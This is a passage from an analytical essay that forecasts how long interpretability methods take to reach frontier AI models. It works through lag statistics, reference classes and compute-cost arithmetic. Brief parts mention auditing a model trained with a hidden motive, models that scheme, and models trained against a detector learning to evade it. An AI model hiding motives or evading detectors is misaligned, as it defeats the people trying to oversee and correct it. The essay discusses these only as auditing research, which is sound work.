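and the chance after a year of waiting to 24 per cent. The 46 per cent is therefore more likely to be too high than too low. A forecaster can reduce the problem by choosing the cases before looking at how they turned out, for example by taking every method in a survey from 2020 and tracing what became of each one.

Abandoned methods also break an assumption behind the calculation. Clark and colleagues point out that a case that drops out must be as likely to have the event later as the cases that remain. Methods A, B and C drop out only because the data end in December 2026, which has nothing to do with their merits. A method that its researchers have given up on has worse prospects than one with an active team, so treating it as merely unfinished makes the forecast too optimistic.

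### One company's share of the record

Clark and colleagues also note that the estimate treats events as independent, and these arrivals are not. Four of the nine happened in two papers. Templeton and colleagues brought sparse autoencoders and steering to Claude 3 Sonnet, and Lieberum and colleagues brought patching and circuit analysis to Chinchilla.

Some of the methods also share authors. Kit Fraser-Taliente, Subhash Kantamneni, Euan Ong and Samuel Marks co-wrote both Karvonen and colleagues' paper on activation oracles and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paper. Jack Lindsey co-wrote the second of these and, according to *Anthropic's New Paper* (2026), the Jacobian lens paper. Some methods also build on others. Transcoders are a modified form of sparse autoencoder, and the steering directions in Claude 3 Sonnet came from a sparse autoencoder. If sparse autoencoders had failed on that model,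 the dates for steering and transcoders would probably have been later too.

All four toy-stage methods that arrived within 24 months did so on Anthropic's models. Without Anthropic's results, sparse autoencoders would have arrived only a month later, with OpenAI's work on GPT-4, but the table has no other company's date for transcoders, activation oracles or steering. If those three had not arrived within 24 months, the chance of arrival in that time would be 1/9, or 11 per cent. This is an extreme case, since another laboratory might well have tried them. Even so, the 46 per cent largely measures how quickly Anthropic tries new tools on its own models, and a change in its policy could make the figure obsolete.

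### What counts as arrival has changed

In 2016, Alain and Bengio could run probes on some of the best image classifiers because the weights were public. By 2024, frontier models were usually commercial products whose activations only their owners could see. The coding rule treats the two situations alike, but a zero lag from 2016 is weak evidence of how soon an outside team could apply a new method to a frontier model now.

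The rule also counts a first result of any quality. For activation oracles, the measured delay ends in December 2025, yet *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the oracle could not identify what a model was confused about when the model's logic puzzle lacked key information. The oracle did better when asked why a reasoning model had changed course, but an editing experiment suggested that its correct answers mostly repeated nearby keywords. On topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle's answers mainly reflected its own knowledge from training.

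Oracles did show some ability on narrower tasks, such as detecting that researchers had subtly steered a model before its text showed the effect. Their limitations also look fixable. But anyone who needs a tool auditors can use should treat 14 months as the minimum for oracles, and the whole curve as optimistic.

### An apparent speed-up

The table seems to show that methods now arrive much faster than they used to. Of the nine that arrived, the five first published before 2024 have a median lag of 24 months, and the four published since then have a median lag of 4.5 months.

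Most of this gap could appear even if nothing had changed. A method from October 2024 cannot yet have a lag of more than 26 months, and one from May 2026 cannot have a lag of more than seven. Slow methods from recent years have not yet worked on frontier models, so a list of successes leaves them out.

Epidemiologists call this right truncation. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes an estimate of the time from COVID-19 infection to symptoms, based on data from early 2020. People with long incubation periods had not yet fallen ill, so the average was 3.49 days before correction and 4.69 days after. Without the correction, a 10-day quarantine would have seemed enough to cover 99 per cent of cases, but the corrected figure was 14 days. In a fast-growing epidemic with long delays,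 the error can halve the estimated average.

Because interpretability is growing fast and its delays are long, a fairer test gives old and new methods the same amount of time. Of the seven methods published before 2024, one (linear probes) arrived within 12 months. Of the methods published since then, four are at least 12 months old, and one of those (transcoders) arrived within that time. With numbers this small, one in four is not noticeably better than one in seven. Over 24 months the newer methods look quicker, since two out of two arrived, compared with three out of seven older ones. But that comparison leaves out method B, which has not arrived and is one month short of 24 months old.

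The Kaplan–Meier estimate corrects for right truncation only if the list includes the unfinished methods, and the list probably has too few of them from 2026. Natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens are in the table because they were used on Claude models from the start and attracted attention. Other methods first published that year on small networks belong there too, each with a wait of a few months so far. Adding them would make little difference to a forecast for a method already a year old, but it would lower the 58 per cent for a method about which nothing is known.

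### The case for a reference class

People tend to underestimate how long their plans will take. This is the main argument against asking the people building a method for a forecast instead of using past lags, despite the many weaknesses of the lags. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described this tendency in 1979 and found that knowing about it does not remove it. Averaging several experts' estimates doesn't cancel the error, because the experts err in the same direction.

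Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, found the same pattern in large public works. Railways cost on average 44.7 per cent more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8 per cent more, and roads 20.4 per cent more. If poor data were the cause, forecasts should have been too high about as often as too low, and the errors should have shrunk as methods improved. Neither happened over 70 years. Flyvbjerg blames both honest optimism and deliberate understatement by people who want their project approved. A research group seeking money for a toy-scale method could be prone to both.

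Comparison with similar cases seems to make forecasts more realistic. In an experiment that Flyvbjerg takes from Lovallo and Kahneman (2003), new students expected on average to do better than 84 per cent of their peers. Students who were first asked about their own and their peers' entrance scores gave ratings 20 per cent lower, which was still too high but more realistic. In Kahneman's curriculum project, the expert also judged the team slightly below average, but everyone carried on anyway.

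Flyvbjerg's method is to choose a class of past projects, find the distribution of their outcomes, and place the new project within that distribution. The class must be broad enough to support statistics but narrow enough that its projects are comparable to the new one. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) calls choosing the class "both art and science" and describes collecting valid data as the hardest part.

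The evidence from public works applies only partly here. Flyvbjerg thinks reference class forecasting helps most with projects that are new to their planners but use familiar technology, such as a city's first railway. He acknowledges that a reference class is harder to choose when the technology is new, as it is with a new interpretability method. Railway planners can also draw on far more than thirteen cases, and the outcomes of those cases don't depend on a few teams.

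### Which class to choose

Philosophers raise a more basic objection: any single case belongs to many classes, and the frequencies in them differ. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) presents this objection in a form adapted from Hájek. A life insurer estimating Alice's chance of dying within a year can group her with people of the same age, the same weight or the same medical history. If the insurer insists on people who match Alice in every respect, the class is empty.

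In one of their examples, 1,000 people attended a rodeo and only 10 paid. Nine of the 10 Boy Scouts present paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout. The chance that he failed to pay is 99 per cent based on the whole crowd, 10 per cent based on the scouts and 33 per cent based on the Canadians, and we can't tell from the frequencies alone which one to use.

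The same difficulty affects the lags. A newly published method has a 58 per cent chance of reaching frontier models within 24 months if it is compared with all the earlier methods, and 46 per cent if it is compared only with those that had a toy stage. Counting only results from outside Anthropic would give a much lower figure. There are good reasons to prefer the toy-stage class for a method that has so far worked only on small networks, but they depend on knowing how these methods develop as well as on statistics.

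The rodeo example also suggests a partial answer, which is to combine what is known about several classes, since this can settle more than choosing one. Nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so one person must belong to both groups. Alfred is the only candidate, so he must have paid. With thirteen methods, combining classes will rarely be so decisive, but a forecaster can still calculate the probability under each plausible class and report the range.

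Roth and Tolbert offer a different reply for people who make many predictions. If two models fit the past equally well but disagree about many cases, the outcomes of those cases will show that at least one model is wrong, and the forecaster can correct it. The models therefore cannot keep disagreeing on a large scale. Roth and Tolbert accept that this does not help with a single forecast. Interpretability produces only a few new methods a year that are worth forecasting, so somebody who records every forecast could eventually use their argument, but perhaps not for a decade.

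### Whether to say "outside view" at all

The term "outside view" once meant forecasting from a reference class. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) writes that people in the effective altruism community had come to use it for many other things as well, including analogy, trend extrapolation, deferring to experts and distrusting anything that sounds weird. Kokotajlo objects less to reference classes than to giving these looser methods the same credibility, since evidence that one method works is not evidence that the others do. Kokotajlo recommends dropping the term and naming the actual procedure.

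The recommendation is easy to follow and suits this problem well, though one can reply that a useful distinction is worth keeping even if people abuse it. A listener who hears "the outside view says five years" can't tell whether the estimate rests on thirteen dated cases or on a vague memory that research is slow. If the forecaster instead says "six of ten methods with a toy stage have arrived, with a median lag of 39 months," anyone who finds an eleventh such method can correct the figures.

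Kahneman and Tversky proposed that forecasters keep what they know about the case, but move their own best guess towards the average of the class and widen the range of outcomes to match. Suppose a researcher who knows a method well gives it an 80 per cent chance of arriving within two years, and the class average is 46 per cent. Weighting the two equally would give 63 per cent. The weight the researcher's estimate deserves depends on whether the method differs from the others in ways that have mattered before.

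## Which features of a method go with a short lag

A researcher who expects a new method to work on frontier models sooner than the base rate implies usually has a reason, such as that it needs little compute or its output is easy to read. That reason should affect the forecast only if earlier methods with the same feature had shorter lags. To check, forecasters need features they can score before they know the outcome, because almost any success looks easy in hindsight.

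### Six questions to ask of a method

The questions below have yes-or-no answers, and a yes should go with a short lag. The answers for each method come from the paper that marks the start of its lag.

1. Trained model: does it work on a model that somebody has already trained?
2. No big helper: does it manage without a second network larger than the layer it studies?
3. Quick to read: can a person read one result in minutes?
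4. Size-proof: do its assumptions hold as well in large, deep networks as in small ones?
5. Usable output: does a result answer somebody's question without further analysis?
6. Insider: did at least one inventor work for a company with a frontier model?

| Method | Lag in months | Trained model | No big helper | Quick to read | Size-proof | Usable output | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
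| Linear probes | 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Natural language autoencoders | 0 | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Jacobian lens | 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Transcoders | 9 | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Activation oracles | 14 | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Sparse autoencoders | 17 | yes | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Steering vectors | 24 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
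| Activation patching | 39 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Circuit analysis | 40 | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Influence functions | over 117 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

The three toy-scale methods are left out because they are the kind of case the checklist is meant to forecast. This makes the record look better than it is, since the lag for one of them is already more than 40 months.

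Some scores are arguable. The insider score for transcoders is based on Neel Nanda's job at Google DeepMind, although the work used small open models. Alain and Bengio score "no" for access, although the weights of leading image classifiers were public in 2016. Counting public weights as access would make Alain and Bengio fit the pattern, but Koh and Liang would then no longer fit it, because they could have used the same classifiers five months later.

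Five of the ten methods are quick, with lags of up to 14 months, and five are slow, with lags of 17 months or more. A feature correctly predicts a method's lag if the method has the feature and is quick, or lacks it and is slow.

| Feature | Yes among the quick five | Yes among the slow five | Right about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 5 | 5 | 5 of 10 |
| No big helper | 2 | 4 | 3 of 10 |
| Quick to read | 4 | 3 | 6 of 10 |
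| Size-proof | 5 | 4 | 6 of 10 |
| Usable output | 4 | 2 | 7 of 10 |
| Insider | 3 | 1 | 7 of 10 |

Usable output and insider inventors do best. Doing without a helper network, which sounds like an obvious advantage, goes with longer lags.

### Why the features might matter

Every method in the grid works on a trained model, so we can't tell from the record how long the lag is for methods that don't. It's still fairly clear why their lag would be longer. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, describes one such method, circuit sparsity, which trains new models with simple circuits instead of explaining existing models. A developer that wanted to use it directly would have to train a second flagship model, and Gao accepts that the approach cannot itself scale to frontier models.

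All four methods that use a large helper network arrived within 17 months, while three of the six without one took more than three years or have not arrived. This is surprising, because training a large helper network can take a lot of compute and storage. *Gemma Scope* (2024) presents more than 400 sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. Training them took over a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3, and the team saved more than 20 million gigabytes of activations. Probes and steering vectors need far less of both.

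The link between helpers and lag is hard to interpret, partly because helpers need very different amounts of compute. Karvonen and colleagues trained an activation oracle in 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and in 90 for one with 70 billion. The link may also reflect publication date. All four helper methods date from December 2022 or later, and Anthropic, founded in 2021, ran every one of them on its own models. The three methods with the longest lags date from 2020 or earlier. Recent methods look quick partly because the slow ones have not yet had time to reach frontier models.

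Human reading time is harder to buy than computing time. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort, while modern models reason over thousands of words. Sparse autoencoders also require reading, because their training produces unlabelled directions. A person or a model must look at the inputs that activate each direction most and guess what they share. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that a label that performs well may fail when the data change. Language models can now do much of this labelling, so the amount of human reading a method needs probably matters less than it did in 2020.

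Usable output matters because an auditor has a release date to meet. Anthropic tested natural language autoencoders on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. An auditor without access to the training data found the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with this tool, and in less than 3 per cent with other interpretability tools. But a company can still use a method with difficult output in an audit if it employs people who can interpret it. For Claude Opus 4.6, for example, Anthropic used attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features as well as a tool that answers in words.

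The case for the insider feature is that people with access to a frontier model can try their method on it. Outsiders published the first results for both sparse autoencoders and activation oracles. Anthropic published its own sparse autoencoder results, on a small model, ten months into the 17-month lag. Templeton and colleagues, who later applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, all worked at Anthropic. The activation oracle paper that included a Claude model had four Anthropic employees among its eleven authors.

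However, part of the correlation between insider authorship and short lags comes from how lag is measured. Insiders can hold back a paper until they have results on one of their best models, which makes the recorded lag zero. Natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens both first appeared with such results. Excluding these two methods leaves only two insider methods, transcoders with a lag of 9 months and circuit analysis with a lag of 40 months.

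### How easily chance produces a seven

With ten methods and six features, one feature is likely to seem linked to short lags by chance. Suppose that lags are unrelated to features. Then each of the 252 ways to choose five of the ten methods is equally likely to give the five with short lags.

Usable output has six yes answers. It is right about at least seven methods if four or five of those six are quick:

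(15 × 4 + 6 × 1) / 252 = 66/252 ≈ 26 per cent

Here 15 is the number of ways to choose four of the six, and 4 is the number of ways to choose the fifth quick method from the rest. The 6 × 1 covers the cases where all five quick methods come from the six. The insider feature, with four yes answers, has the same 26 per cent chance, and so does the helper feature. If the three were independent, the chance that at least one would reach seven would be

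1 − (1 − 66/252)³ ≈ 60 per cent

The features are not quite independent, because they describe the same ten methods. In 155 of the 252 ways to choose five short-lag methods from the ten (62 per cent), at least one feature in the actual grid classifies seven or more methods correctly. A best score of seven is therefore unsurprising even if none of the features matters.

A second test leaves out one method at a time, picks the feature that most often gives the correct prediction for the other nine, and uses it to predict the one left out. If features tie, the test uses their majority prediction.

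| Method left out | Best feature on the other nine | Prediction | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | Insider | slow | quick |
| Natural language autoencoders | Usable output, insider | quick | quick |
| Jacobian lens | Usable output, insider | quick | quick |
| Transcoders | Usable output | slow | quick |
| Activation oracles | Insider | slow | quick |
| Sparse autoencoders | Usable output, insider, size-proof | slow | slow |
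| Steering vectors | Usable output | quick | slow |
| Activation patching | Four features tie | undecided | slow |
| Circuit analysis | Insider | quick | slow |
| Influence functions | Usable output | quick | slow |

Three predictions are right, six are wrong and one is undecided, so random guessing would probably have done better. The test is somewhat harsh, because leaving out a method makes any feature that fails on it look better, but a strong pattern would still have passed.

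A forecaster can count a method's yes answers instead of picking one feature. The quick methods average 4.6 yes answers and the slow ones 3.8. Classifying methods with at least five yes answers as quick, and the rest as slow, is right for seven of the ten methods, no better than using the best single feature. Dropping the helper question and lowering the cut-off to four raises that to eight. But the only reason to drop the question is that yes answers to it were more common among the slow methods, and a forecaster who allows such changes can make almost any checklist fit ten cases.

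### Two methods the checklist gets wrong

Sparse autoencoders have the fewest yes answers in the grid, two out of six, yet they reached Claude 3 Sonnet in 17 months. The checklist omits how predictably they improved with more training compute. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), the work on GPT-4, found that reconstruction error fell along a power law as training compute rose, except for the smallest autoencoders. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by the same proportion, so a laboratory can estimate the error of a large run from small ones.

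The same work notes that reconstruction error can mislead, because a larger dictionary makes reconstruction easier and researchers want the features, not the reconstruction. Natural language autoencoders may have a similar weakness. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that scores on all its tests improved early in training, but that long training could make the tool worse at some auditing tasks. A method that improves steadily on an imperfect measure can reach large models before anyone knows how useful it is.

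Influence functions are an exception in the opposite direction, because their lag has been the longest despite four yes answers, twice as many as sparse autoencoders have. They don't even require retraining. The only no that sets them apart is for an assumption about the shape of the loss, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes as generally violated in deep networks. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) explains two consequences. The loss can curve so sharply in a very deep network that the formula's approximation breaks down, and the usual shortcuts for handling the matrix H also become unreliable with depth.

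Grosse and colleagues partly got round this by testing their estimates against how the trained network would respond near its current parameters, instead of against full retraining. Compute was a separate obstacle. The older procedure could take thousands of steps per query, each requiring about as much computation as a gradient, and nobody had applied it to a model with more than 300 million parameters. The method also needs the training data, which outsiders rarely have for a commercial model, and no question on the checklist covers this requirement.

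### How far to move a forecast

The checklist supports only a small adjustment. Seven of the ten methods had a toy stage that outsiders could see, and four of those seven arrived within 24 months, or 57 per cent. Two of the three with usable output arrived in that time, against two of the four without. Taken at face value, the feature is worth 17 percentage points, but with such small groups it is safer to pull both figures towards the average. Giving the average the weight of ten extra cases, which is a judgement, produces

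(2 + 10 × 4/7) / (3 + 10) ≈ 59 per cent with usable output

(2 + 10 × 4/7) / (4 + 10) ≈ 55 per cent without

A forecaster can therefore move the base rate up or down by about two percentage points for this feature. The base rate to adjust is the earlier estimate of 46 per cent, because 57 per cent is too high when the grid omits the unfinished toy-scale methods.

A method that requires training a new model warrants a much larger cut in its estimated chance of a short lag, despite the lack of past cases. The training is part of how the method works, so enthusiasm at a laboratory can't remove the need for it.

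### Whether the methods that arrive first answer smaller questions

A method that works early on frontier models is less useful if researchers can answer only easy questions with it. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* found that patching scaled easily to Chinchilla, but the explanation it led to was still partial.

Methods that read what a model represents or change its behaviour seem to have shorter lags than methods that find where a computation happens, how it works or which training data produced it. The first group are probes, lenses, oracles, natural language autoencoders and steering vectors, which all had lags of 24 months or less. The second are patching, circuit analysis and influence functions, which all had lags of at least 39 months. Such a pattern is easy to find after seeing the lags, so it needs testing on new methods before forecasters give it any weight.

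More elaborate methods do not always give deeper answers. In a joint review of the field, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare an attribution graph to a record of one run of a program. The graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it does not directly show how the model adds numbers in general. Other researchers have found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them with something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs break this structure into separate features for particular combinations of inputs, like entries in a lookup table.

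Nanda thinks researchers should usually start with simple methods. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends trying prompts, steering, probes and the model's written reasoning first, and designing something new only when those fail. It recommends this partly because progress on ambitious reverse-engineering has been disappointing, and partly because most existing techniques work poorly on the behaviour that now matters, which involves large models acting over many steps. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites work on Claude's awareness of being tested, in which simple steering was more effective than complex methods.

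Gao argues for ambitious interpretability work by comparing it to debugging. A programmer can print a few values at a time and guess what is wrong, or use a debugger and discover several false assumptions at once. Simple interpretability tools are like printing values, and they may not distinguish a model that is scheming from one that only behaves as if it were. Gao also expects future systems to differ greatly from current ones, so a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning, while an understanding of why it worked could carry over.

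The 2022 circuit in GPT-2 small used more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's newer method, circuit sparsity, explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand the result in a day. Gao acknowledges that the comparison favours circuit sparsity because its models were built to be interpretable. Every existing technique still scores zero on the strictest tests Gao's team can devise.

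One reply to Gao's essay doubts that full understanding is possible. Answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model, which is hard in practice because backup components take over when others fail. Another reply defends the goal of full understanding, arguing that training a model against a simple detector encourages it to evade the detector, while a deeper explanation might let developers correct the cause. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to how Nanda's approach measures success. If every project must beat methods that never look inside the model, work will survive if it scores well, whether or not it adds understanding.

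For a team planning 6 to 18 months ahead, Nanda has the better argument, because tools that already run on frontier models can help with the next audit. Gao's case gets stronger as the horizon lengthens. They could still agree on the forecast. Gao hopes that researchers would learn from an interpretable version of GPT-1 how to build an interpretable GPT-2, and that later methods would use what they found. If that happens, circuit sparsity might never reach a frontier model, and under the coding rule its contribution would appear only as a short lag for a successor with a different name.

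## How falling computing costs change the estimate

Some methods stay at toy scale because running them on a frontier model would take too much computing. Computing gets cheaper, so a forecaster could try to estimate when such a method will become affordable from what it costs now and how fast that cost is falling. The rate is easy to get wrong because published figures measure different things. For example, AI chip performance per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, while the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year.

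### What four kinds of method cost

Computing work is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication. A network with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP to process a token, since each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training adds a backward pass that takes about twice as much again, so training on D tokens costs about

6 × N × D

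The examples below use an invented target model with 100 billion parameters, 80 layers and 10,000 numbers per activation, trained on 10 trillion tokens. Training it took 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A linear probe has one weight for each of the d numbers in an activation. Training it on n stored activations, with e passes through the data, takes 6 × d × n × e FLOP. With d = 10,000, 100,000 activations and ten passes, that is 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, which a laptop can do in about a second. Producing the activations takes far more compute. If each comes from a different 100-token text, the target has to process 10 million tokens, which takes 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is still only about a three-millionth of the compute used to train the target.

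A sparse autoencoder with m features has about 2dm weights, where d is the width of the target model's activations. Training it on T tokens takes 12 × d × m × T FLOP, plus 2 × N × T to run the target, which has N parameters. With a million features and 10 billion tokens, training the autoencoder takes 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP and running the target takes 2 × 10²¹. One run of the target supplies activations for every layer, so covering all 80 layers takes about 9.8 × 10²² FLOP, or 1.6 per cent of the compute used to train the target. With 34 million features at each layer, the size of the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, it would take over half.

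A natural language autoencoder requires reinforcement learning on two copies of the target, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study. If it keeps a fraction f of the target, each token of a description costs 2N to write, 6N to train the verbaliser and 6fN to train the reconstructor. For k descriptions of t tokens, the total is

(8 + 6f) × N × t × k

This leaves out the initial training on summaries. If f is two-thirds, 5 million descriptions of 500 tokens each would take 3 × 10²¹ FLOP.

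The 5 million is a guess based on a real run. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that this stage took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips for Gemma-3-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at 40 per cent of top speed the chips did

16 × 36 × 3,600 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 8.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP

which is enough for about 5 million descriptions by the formula. If Google trained the model on 14 trillion tokens, the autoencoder took about 0.04 per cent as much compute as the model.

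The last case is a model that developers train from scratch to be interpretable. Training it takes 6 × N × D × (1 + c) floating-point operations, where c is the fraction of extra computation that the interpretable parts add. In the table, c is assumed to be 1 per cent.

| Method | Cost in FLOP | Example | Share of the target's training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, stored activations | 6den | 6 × 10¹⁰ | one part in 100 trillion |
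| Sparse autoencoder, one layer | 12dmT + 2NT | 3.2 × 10²¹ | 0.05% |
| Natural language autoencoder | (8 + 6f)Ntk | 3 × 10²¹ | 0.05% |
| Interpretable model from scratch | 6ND(1 + c) | 6.06 × 10²⁴ | 101% |

These figures are rough, but no plausible correction would close the gap between the last row and the others. Better results can still cost much more. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the variance their autoencoders explained rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size multiplies the training cost by about the same factor.

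Using a finished tool also takes compute, and this matters more for the production lag than for the research lag. A probe adds about a ten-millionth to the compute needed to process a token, and the encoder of a million-feature autoencoder adds a tenth. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so describing a token's activation takes some 500 times as much compute as processing the token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, and infeasible to do so throughout a model's reinforcement learning.

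### How long a cost barrier lasts

Suppose that a method costs R times what anyone would pay, and that its cost falls by a factor of g each year. After t years the cost has fallen by a factor of gᵗ. The barrier disappears when gᵗ equals R, so the wait is

t = ln R / ln g

For a 1,000-fold barrier, the answer depends heavily on g.

| Yearly fall in cost | Wait for a 1,000-fold fall |
|---|---|
| 13-fold | 2.7 years |
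| 4.7-fold | 4.5 years |
| 1.49-fold | 17 years |
| 1.4-fold | about 20 years |

The 13-fold rate comes from Roodman and Bye's 2026 Epoch AI article, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold fall.

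Cheaper chips can explain very little of this fall. If hardware performance per dollar grew 49 per cent a year, it would have improved about 1.8-fold in 18 months, leaving a factor of 400 to explain. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which estimates a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year, attributes it to economic forces, hardware and better algorithms. A newer model can reach the old score with fewer FLOP per question, and competition can lower prices.

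None of this makes a FLOP 13 times cheaper. Training a sparse autoencoder on a particular model requires running that model, not a smaller model that does equally well on a science test. Someone who applied the 13-fold rate to a barrier measured in FLOP would therefore expect it to last under three years, when it might last seventeen.

The rate does apply to some of the work. A language model can label features, read an attribution graph and test what a neuron responds to, so a cheaper model that does these tasks equally well directly lowers their cost. But progress on benchmarks may not carry over to these tasks. *The Price of Progress* cites a study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and only 3.23-fold on another.

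The price of a given score also falls more slowly over time. Roodman and Bye found that it drops 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance. One reader of the article, Nils Lehr, objected that investors' money lets AI companies sell at a loss, so some of the fall in price may not reflect a fall in cost.

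### What chips cost now

Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by about 49 per cent a year since 2023, with a 90 per cent interval of 36 to 66 per cent. At those rates, a 1,000-fold cost barrier would take 14 to 22 years to overcome.

The data cover only three years, but a comparison over nine years gives the same rate. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, and is about 200 times as powerful. That makes it 37 times as cost-effective, an improvement of 49 per cent a year.

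The improvement comes in bursts. It was only 6 per cent a year from 2023 to the middle of 2024, then rose to roughly 100 per cent a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A forecast for the next 18 months therefore depends more on when a new generation of chips ships than on the average rate of improvement.

Epoch's figures also use purchase prices and the chips' theoretical top speed, and the series ends in 2025. Most outside researchers rent their chips, and rents have recently gone up. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports a 40 per cent rise for the H100. According to Eastmoney's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026), Nvidia's Colette Kress said on an earnings call in November 2026 that customers were renewing leases on older Hopper chips at up to twice the original price. The price per token of AI models' output was still falling at the time, so an academic group's experiments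 could have become more expensive in the same year that using a chatbot became much cheaper.

The cost of running methods that generate a lot of text may fall somewhat faster than the FLOP trend suggests, because text generation depends on a chip's memory as well as its arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing capacity supported about 1.8 times as much agent work. A natural language autoencoder could benefit from the same change, because much of its running time goes to generating descriptions.

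### When the cost grows with the frontier

A laboratory can also overcome a cost barrier by spending more. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If each dollar also buys 1.49 times as much, Anthropic's compute grows about sixfold a year. A method that needs a fixed number of FLOP, 1,000 times more than the company would spend on it today, would then become affordable in

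ln 1,000 / ln 6 ≈ 3.9 years

This assumes that the company keeps devoting the same share of its compute to such tools.

The calculation fails for a method whose cost rises with the size of the frontier model. Let the FLOP that the method needs grow by a factor of k each year, while the compute a laboratory can buy grows by a factor of b. The wait becomes

t = ln R / (ln b − ln k)

When k equals b, the denominator is zero and the barrier never falls. Suppose an interpretable model needs 1,000 times as much training compute as an ordinary model of the same ability, and developers use all their extra compute to train larger ordinary models. The ratio stays at 1,000 however cheap a FLOP becomes. In 3.9 years, a developer could build an interpretable model as capable as today's best model by spending its whole training budget on it, but the best ordinary model would by then be 3.9 years more advanced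 than today's. Circuit sparsity faces this kind of barrier because its models need much more compute than ordinary models of equal ability.

Developers have good reason to use cheaper FLOP this way. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls compute scaling the key to AI progress. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running frontier models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the price of a given level of performance fell.

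The leading developers rarely disclose the size of their training runs, but prices give an idea of what they can afford. At the end of 2025, a dollar spent on AI chips bought about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations a second on average, or 8.75 × 10¹⁰ operations on 16-bit numbers. A billion dollars' worth of chips running for 100 days at 40 per cent of top speed would perform

10⁹ × 8.75 × 10¹⁰ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

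This is 50 times the cost of the hypothetical target. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so it could easily afford a run of this size, though its spending on any single model is unknown.

Some methods need a smaller share of the target model's training compute when the target is larger. A developer could use 50 times the compute by training a model with about seven times as many parameters on seven times as many tokens. A natural language autoencoder with the same number of descriptions would then need seven times as much compute, and its share would fall from 0.05 to about 0.007 per cent. An interpretable model of the same size as the target, trained on the same data, would need 50 times as much, so its share would stay at 101 per cent.

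### Savings from better methods

Researchers can lower a barrier faster than chipmakers do if they find a way to need fewer FLOP. One recent attempt concerns trained lenses such as the tuned lens, which need a d × d matrix for every place in the model that they read. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, present a cheaper version called OmniLens. It replaces the matrix L with

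L = I + (α/r) × B × A

Here I leaves the activation unchanged, α is a fixed scale, and B and A are narrow matrices, where B has r columns and A has r rows. Together they contain 2dr numbers instead of d². For a model with 8,192 numbers per activation and r set to 64, that is 1.6 per cent as many, which gives the headline reduction of up to 98.4 per cent. On LLaMA-3.3-70B, the researchers read six kinds of location per layer instead of one and still trained 90.5 per cent fewer parameters than the standard design.

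Shrinking the matrix reduces a lens's parameters but removes only about 6 per cent of the lens's own arithmetic, because the lens still has to score every token in the vocabulary after translating an activation. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, scoring takes a billion multiplications, while translation with the full matrix takes 67 million.

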